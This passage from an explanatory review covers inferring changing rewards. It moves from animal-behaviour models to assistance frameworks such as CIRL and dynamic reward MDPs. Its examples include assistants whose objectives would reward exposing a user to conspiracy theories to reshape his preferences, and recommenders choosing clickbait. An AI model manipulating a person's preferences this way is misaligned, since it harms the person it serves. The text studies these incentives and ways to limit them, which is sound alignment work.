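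Two rewards with equally few switches can fit the same policy, and the algorithm returns the earliest possible switching times. Cao and colleagues' result suggests that, if the switching times are correct, each interval must be long enough, and its possible routes varied enough, to determine a fixed reward up to a constant.

Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 5 by 5 grid with 50 steps, where the true reward switched five times. The last column gives the adjusted Rand index for the division into intervals. Each row averages over ten reward functions.

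| Trajectories | Switches found | Agreement with the true intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact policy | 5.0 | 1.00 |

With less data, the method finds too few switches, because it allows for error in the estimated policy and the allowance grows as the data shrink. For a state visited n times at a given step, the allowance for each probability is √(log(2/(1 − δ)) / 2n), where δ is the confidence level, here 0.9999. Eight million trajectories give about 320,000 visits to each cell at each step, and an allowance of about 0.004. Ashwood and colleagues' 200 mouse trips could give at most 200 visits to one place at one second, for an allowance of 0.16. If the trips were spread evenly over the maze, the allowance would exceed 1, so the data would rule out nothing. Finding no switches in so little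 data would be poor evidence that the reward was stable.

The second prior assumes that a few maps make up the reward at every step, as in DIRL. The rewards at all T steps can be written as the columns of a matrix. If K maps are enough, every column is a weighted sum of those maps, so the matrix has rank K. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which tends to produce a low rank. This problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a poor local optimum, as DIRL's alternating procedure can.

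They tested it on a simulated agent with one map for home and one for water, whose weights followed a random walk. Once they had aligned the recovered maps with the true ones, the match was closer than DIRL's. In a more demanding test, they used the rewards to predict behaviour in two new environments, one with barriers and one with "sticky" cells that usually hold the agent in place. The table gives log-likelihoods, where values closer to zero are better.

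| Source of the predictions | Barriers | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| DIRL | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Fixed maximum-entropy reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The low-rank reward did nearly as well as the true one. With barriers, the rewards inferred by DIRL and by the fixed-reward model both did worse than the agent's old policy. However, each method learned from the exact optimal policy in the original environment, which no one has for an animal. DIRL may also have been at a disadvantage because it assumes that agents don't know their future rewards, and the simulated agent did.

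Both priors favour simplicity, which is a reasonable way to choose between explanations that fit equally well, though it can still lead to the wrong answer. The search correctly finds no switches for the animal at the ridge, but it would also find none if that animal had lost its thirst at a rate that produced the same probabilities.

### Animals that see the change coming

DIRL, HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM calculate each policy as though its reward will never change. An animal that knows its wants will change can leave early, so its behavior can differ greatly from the calculated policy.

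Suppose an animal starts at a water cell that gives a reward of 1 per step in steps 1 to 4 and nothing afterwards. Home is four moves away and gives a reward of 2 per step in steps 5 to 8 and nothing before. The animal doesn't discount future rewards, and the recording ends after step 8.

| Animal leaves after step | Earned at the water | Earned at home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
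| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

An animal with foresight leaves after step 1, arrives home at step 5 and earns 9. An animal without foresight stays at the water as long as it is rewarded there. It leaves only after step 5, when home has become the better place. It would arrive home at step 9, and it earns 4.

A model that assumes no foresight is right about the second animal. But because the first animal leaves after step 1, the model must infer that home was already more rewarding at step 1, four steps before the reward changed. The error comes from the length of the walk home, so a longer walk could make the inferred change even earlier.

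A switching model could include foresight by making the intention part of the state. With the hidden Markov model's transition probabilities A_jk, the value of an action becomes

Q_j(s, a) = r_j(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Σ_k A_jk V_k(s′)

The agent now averages over the intentions it may have next. If we set A_jj to 1 in this formula but still let the intention switch in the recording, we get the agent without foresight. Shehab and colleagues' recursion already includes foresight, because it uses the reward at step t + 1 to compute the value of an action at step t.

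The discount factor can partly hide the difference. If an animal expects its current want to end with probability p at each step, with no other want replacing it, it values future rewards roughly as though its discount factor were γ(1 − p). With γ = 0.99, a 29% chance each second that the want will end would look like a discount factor of 0.7, the value that best fitted Ashwood and colleagues' thirsty mice. Those mice may have been more patient than an animal whose true discount factor was 0.7, since a successful trip to the port soon ended the chance of more water.

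If an animal's reward is unrestricted, a good fit can't show whether the animal foresees changes in that reward. Replacing V_t+1 with V_t in the reward formula gives the formula for an agent that expects its present reward to last forever, and V can be chosen just as freely. The same behaviour therefore fits both kinds of agent, with different rewards.

Short-sighted behaviour can make inference easier if the observer knows about it. In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that most of the biases they studied, at some strength, made behaviour more informative about the reward than fully rational behaviour. In one of their examples, a far-sighted driver merges the same way whether they like high or low speeds, while a short-sighted driver who likes high speeds starts to overtake. In the water example, the animal without foresight shows when its reward changed, because its behaviour changes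 at the same time.

### Experiments that could separate the accounts

To resolve these ambiguities, an experimenter has to change one thing at a time, and each account predicts a different response. More recordings of the same animal in the same maze would not resolve them.

| Account | Change | Expected result if the account is right |
|---|---|---|
| The port is empty | Let the port refill at once | The mouse stays for another drop |
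| The mouse has had enough | Give it water before the trip | It is less likely to go to the port |
| The mouse is still learning | Restore its original thirst and test it again | Its behaviour does not return to where it started |
| Payments are random | Repeat the same choice many times in the same state | Choices do not come in runs |
| Discounting is hyperbolic | Add the same delay to both options | The preference can reverse |
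| The mouse foresees the change | Move home closer | It leaves later |

The examples above give exact predictions for the last two rows. Near the doughnut shop, the walker prefers the doughnut, 1.00 to 0.75. Adding three steps to both options restores the starting values, and the walker prefers the café again. With exponential discounting, the added delay would never reverse the preference. In the water example, if home is two moves away instead of four, the animal with foresight should leave after step 3 instead of step 1. The animal without foresight would leave after step 5 in both cases.

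Some of these accounts can be true at the same time, so evidence for one does not rule out the others. A mouse may find the port empty and also be less thirsty. The port is the easiest to test first, because an experimenter can change the 90-second rule without giving the mouse any extra water before it decides whether to leave.

Changing the maze would help measure the reward itself. Cao and colleagues prove that if an agent has the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, its two policies determine that reward up to a constant. An experimenter could open and close passages in the labyrinth while keeping mice equally thirsty, then repeat both layouts with sated mice. Each level of thirst would give its own reward map, and comparing the differences between places in the two maps would show what thirst changed. With 127 places and 4 actions, the two policies give 508 equations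 for 254 unknown values, which is enough if the layouts differ sufficiently. If the layouts are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies would become large errors in the reward.

This design still requires assumptions about how the mice plan, and the assumption that opening a passage does not itself change what they want. If the experiment showed that thirst raises the value of water, one researcher could say that the reward changes with thirst, and another that a fixed reward depends on thirst. They would predict different behaviour only if the mouse anticipated its thirst. To test whether it does, an experimenter could signal to a sated mouse that the water port will soon close for several hours. If the mouse responds by going to drink, it is anticipating its thirst.

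## Which reward an assistant should act on when the inferred reward changes

An assistant must choose which reward to act on. With thirst the choice is easy, because the assistant should stop bringing water to an animal that has had enough. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a harder case. To protect her health, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. A scientist describing her behaviour could report both preferences with their dates, but the assistant has to either order the food or refuse.

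### A reward drawn once, at the start

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model assistance as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are their actions, but only the human knows the reward parameter θ. The game runs as follows:

1. Chance draws the starting state and θ from a distribution P₀(s₀, θ).
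2. The human sees θ. The robot knows only P₀.
3. Both players see the current state, choose their actions and receive the reward. Each also sees what the other did.
4. The world moves to a new state with probability T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), and play returns to step 3.

θ is defined as a "static" parameter. It is drawn at the start of the game and affects the reward but not the transition function T, so nothing that happens during the game can change it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the players have an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, a probability distribution over θ. As in the Bayesian likelihood, that belief describes uncertainty about a single reward.

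In their example, the players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She can make two items, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she makes two staples whenever θ is below ⅓, and the robot knows this. When she makes two staples, the robot infers that θ is between 0 and ⅓. Under a uniform prior, the average of that range is ⅙, so the robot's best action is to make 90 staples.

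The game also gives the human a reason to teach, which ordinary IRL leaves out. A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples and would make two of them if she considered only her own output. A robot that expected this would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one staple and one paperclip, her own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

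Suppose the game runs for many rounds, and the human makes staples for the first ten, then changes her mind and makes paperclips from then on. If the robot assumes strict thresholds, no value of θ fits both kinds of round, and its belief is undefined. If it instead assumes that she chooses her own two items by a Boltzmann policy on their value, with α = 3, it responds slowly. It keeps making 90 staples until she has made paperclips for seven rounds, then makes 50 of each, and switches to 90 paperclips only after she has made them for 16. If her θ is now ⅚, a batch of 90 staples is worth 15 to her and a batch of 90 paperclips is worth 75. While it makes 50 of each, the robot acts as if she had almost no preference, which was never true of her.

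Even if she could tell the robot that she had changed her mind, a robot with this model could treat her words only as evidence of what θ had been all along. The game can represent a change only if she knows about it from the first round. In that case, θ could stand for "staples for ten rounds, then paperclips", because the state includes the round number.

### A reward that the assistant can move

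The forum post *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* imagines a human and an AI making dinner together. The AI can ask clarifying questions, but if it remarks on how healthy or popular a dish is, it may change which dish the human wants. In the cooperative game, such a remark can help the robot learn θ but can't change θ.

Carroll and colleagues' model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), allows both. It has states, actions and a set of reward parameters, and its transition function is

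T(s_t+1, θ_t+1 | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

Here θ can change at each step, and the assistant's action a_t can influence how it changes. Carroll and colleagues call θ the person's cognitive state because it includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which assigns a reward to any event, including events that happen while the person has a different θ. A person can therefore object now to being manipulated later, even if they would be happy with it at the time.

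Moving θ into the state would make the reward fixed, as it did for thirst, but it wouldn't tell the assistant what to do. Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring a whole trajectory can be rewritten as an ordinary fixed reward, if the state includes enough history. Someone still has to choose the scoring rule. They compare eight, of which three are the most natural starting points:

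- initial reward, Σ_t R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), which judges every step by what the person wanted at the start;
- real-time reward, Σ_t R_θ_t(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), which judges each step by what the person wants at that step;
- final reward, Σ_t R_θ_H(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), which judges every step by what the person wants at the end, after H steps.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. One exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and if the assistant then does nothing, he returns to his natural state. In his natural state, he values inaction by the assistant at 10 per step and exposure at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he values exposure at 100 and inaction at −100. The table gives the totals over five steps if Bob starts in his natural state.

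| Objective | Never expose him | Expose him at every step | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 50 | −500 | Never expose |
| Real-time reward | 50 | 300 | Expose |
| Final reward | 50 | 500 | Expose |

Under real-time reward, the assistant accepts a loss of 100 at the first step because Bob will enjoy the other four. With only two steps, the loss and the gain would cancel, and doing nothing would score higher. Under final reward, natural Bob's objection doesn't count, so the assistant would expose him even if there were only one step.

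If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, an assistant that acts on his initial reward would keep exposing him to conspiracy theories forever, so this objective is less safe than it looks. If he recovered by chance, the assistant would try to turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Asking him again later might not help, since by then he would ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, interpret their analysis as grouping IRL with the initial-reward objective, because IRL prioritizes the early preferences that people reveal in demonstrations.

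An assistant that acts on a person's initial reward can also push them away from the preferences it is meant to respect. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. If his assistant motivates him to become one, he will come to hate it and lose 10 units of reward per step. An assistant that acts on his initial reward still makes him a poet and keeps him one.

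Shortening the assistant's planning horizon removes some of these incentives and creates others. A recommender system that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to reshape a user's tastes for later reward. But it will choose clickbait, which yields reward immediately and makes users trust its recommendations less afterwards. A system with a longer horizon would take that loss of trust into account.

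The numbers in Bob's example don't determine which objective is right, because Carroll and colleagues use the same ones for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes while tired and welcomes once she has energy. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other assistant to leave Bob alone, but any objective that depends only on the rewards and transitions gives the same result in both cases.

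### Inaction, or a judgement about influence

Carroll and colleagues' most cautious objective, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if it does at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the acceptable policies, it picks one that no other policy can improve on under one reward function without doing worse under another. The assistant may still influence people, but only in ways that all their possible selves would accept. For Bob and Diana, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing.

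Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. A designer must choose between adding value only where it is unambiguous, which favours inaction, and making contested judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Their examples are small and assume that the designer knows every reward function and how the assistant's actions change it. The difficulty they identify would therefore remain even if inference were perfect, and real systems would also have to learn what the examples assume is known.

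They also assume that doing nothing is an available action with a clear meaning. For a news feed, which has to show something, it is hard to say what that action would be. Kanwal and Tran go further and argue that influence is unavoidable and often good, as in education, so the aim should be to limit it. One of their proposed limits compares the person's expected preferences under the assistant's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

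Δ(t) = d( E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t] )

Here d measures the distance between the two averages. Δ(t) must stay below a ceiling at every step, and its sum over all steps must stay within a budget. The baseline can be something other than inaction. For a teaching assistant, it could be what a human tutor would do. This could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, since a human trainer would nudge her too, but only because the designer has chosen a baseline that permits nudging. Comparing averages also has the drawback that a policy with a one-in-ten chance of converting Bob completely counts the same as one certain to move him a tenth of the way.

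Another of Kanwal and Tran's limits uses information that isn't in the reward numbers. It forbids an assistant from increasing, on average, the factual errors in beliefs that shape a person's preferences. That would rule out feeding Bob false theories but allow the trainer to nudge Diana. By contrast, their requirement that the person endorse the outcome at the end would allow Bob's conversion, because by then he approves of it.

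Kanwal and Tran present a framework but no experiments, and they leave open the distance measure, the baseline and the size of every limit. They acknowledge that their limits reflect normative choices and are not uniquely correct. They warn that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes the system's response depend on the cause of the change. If people's later decisions reflect better-formed preferences, the change is legitimate and the system should follow it, for example by giving those decisions more weight. If the decisions merely fluctuate, a fitting method robust to noise is more suitable. Alice's order for fast food could be a considered change of mind or a moment of temptation, and her assistant would need to know which before applying this advice.

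### Following a reward as it moves

Giving later decisions more weight is what a tracking algorithm does. The simplest one for the imaginary animal updates its estimate x̂ after every choice:

x̂_new = x̂_old + μ( y − P(water | x̂_old) )

where y is 1 if the animal went to the water and 0 if it went home, and μ is the step size. Each update makes the latest choice slightly more probable under the model. If μ shrank towards zero, the estimate would settle down and eventually stop responding to change. A constant μ keeps it responsive, because the influence of older choices fades.

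Choosing a step size means trading off lag against noise. The table gives approximate values for three step sizes when the animal's x drops suddenly from +2 to −2.

| Step size μ | Choices until the estimate turns negative | Standard deviation of the estimate while x is steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 174 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 35 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.5 |

The lag is proportional to 1/μ and the variance is roughly μ/2, so halving the lag doubles the variance. With the smallest step, the estimate would not yet be negative after 100 sated choices. With the largest, a single mistaken choice by a thirsty animal lowers the estimate from 2 to about 1.56. The hidden Markov model described earlier switched its inferred reward after only two visits home, but it was given both rewards in advance.

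Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, apply a constant step to a harder problem. They observe agents that are still searching for the best value of some decision variable z, using noisy estimates of the slope of their expected reward R(z). Each agent's movements reveal those estimates to the observer. The observer's own point v then moves according to

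v_k+1 = v_k + μ[ (β/2) K(z_k − v_k) g_k + ∇p(v_k) ] p(v_k) + √μ p(v_k) n_k

where g_k is the agent's slope estimate at z_k, p is the probability density of the agents' starting points and n_k is random noise. The weight K is small when the agent is far from v, since a slope measured there says little about the reward at v. The constant β is the agents' step size divided by μ. In the long run, v visits each place with probability proportional to exp(βR), so the logarithm of how often it visits a place gives the reward there, up to scale and an additive constant.

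Krishnamurthy and Yin analyse rewards that jump at random times, either more slowly than the algorithm adapts, at about the same speed, or faster. They find the middle case the most difficult. In that case, the estimate behaves in the limit like a random process whose rules switch whenever the reward does. When the reward jumps much faster than the algorithm adapts, we expect the algorithm to learn only an average of the rewards.

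*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents the same method as a way to track the changing goals of an adversary's sensor, such as a radar. The observer wants to predict the radar rather than assist it, so an accurate estimate of its current goals is enough.

Tracking the reward as it changes isn't enough for an assistant. A tracker that updates quickly would soon infer that Alice wants fast food and that Bob wants conspiracy theories, and an assistant that always acted on the latest estimate would supply both. A tracker that updates slowly would delay this, but it would be just as slow to reflect a change that Alice had thought through. A tracker also can't determine whether the assistant caused the change, because it observes only how Alice's preferences developed with the assistant, not how they would have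 developed without it.
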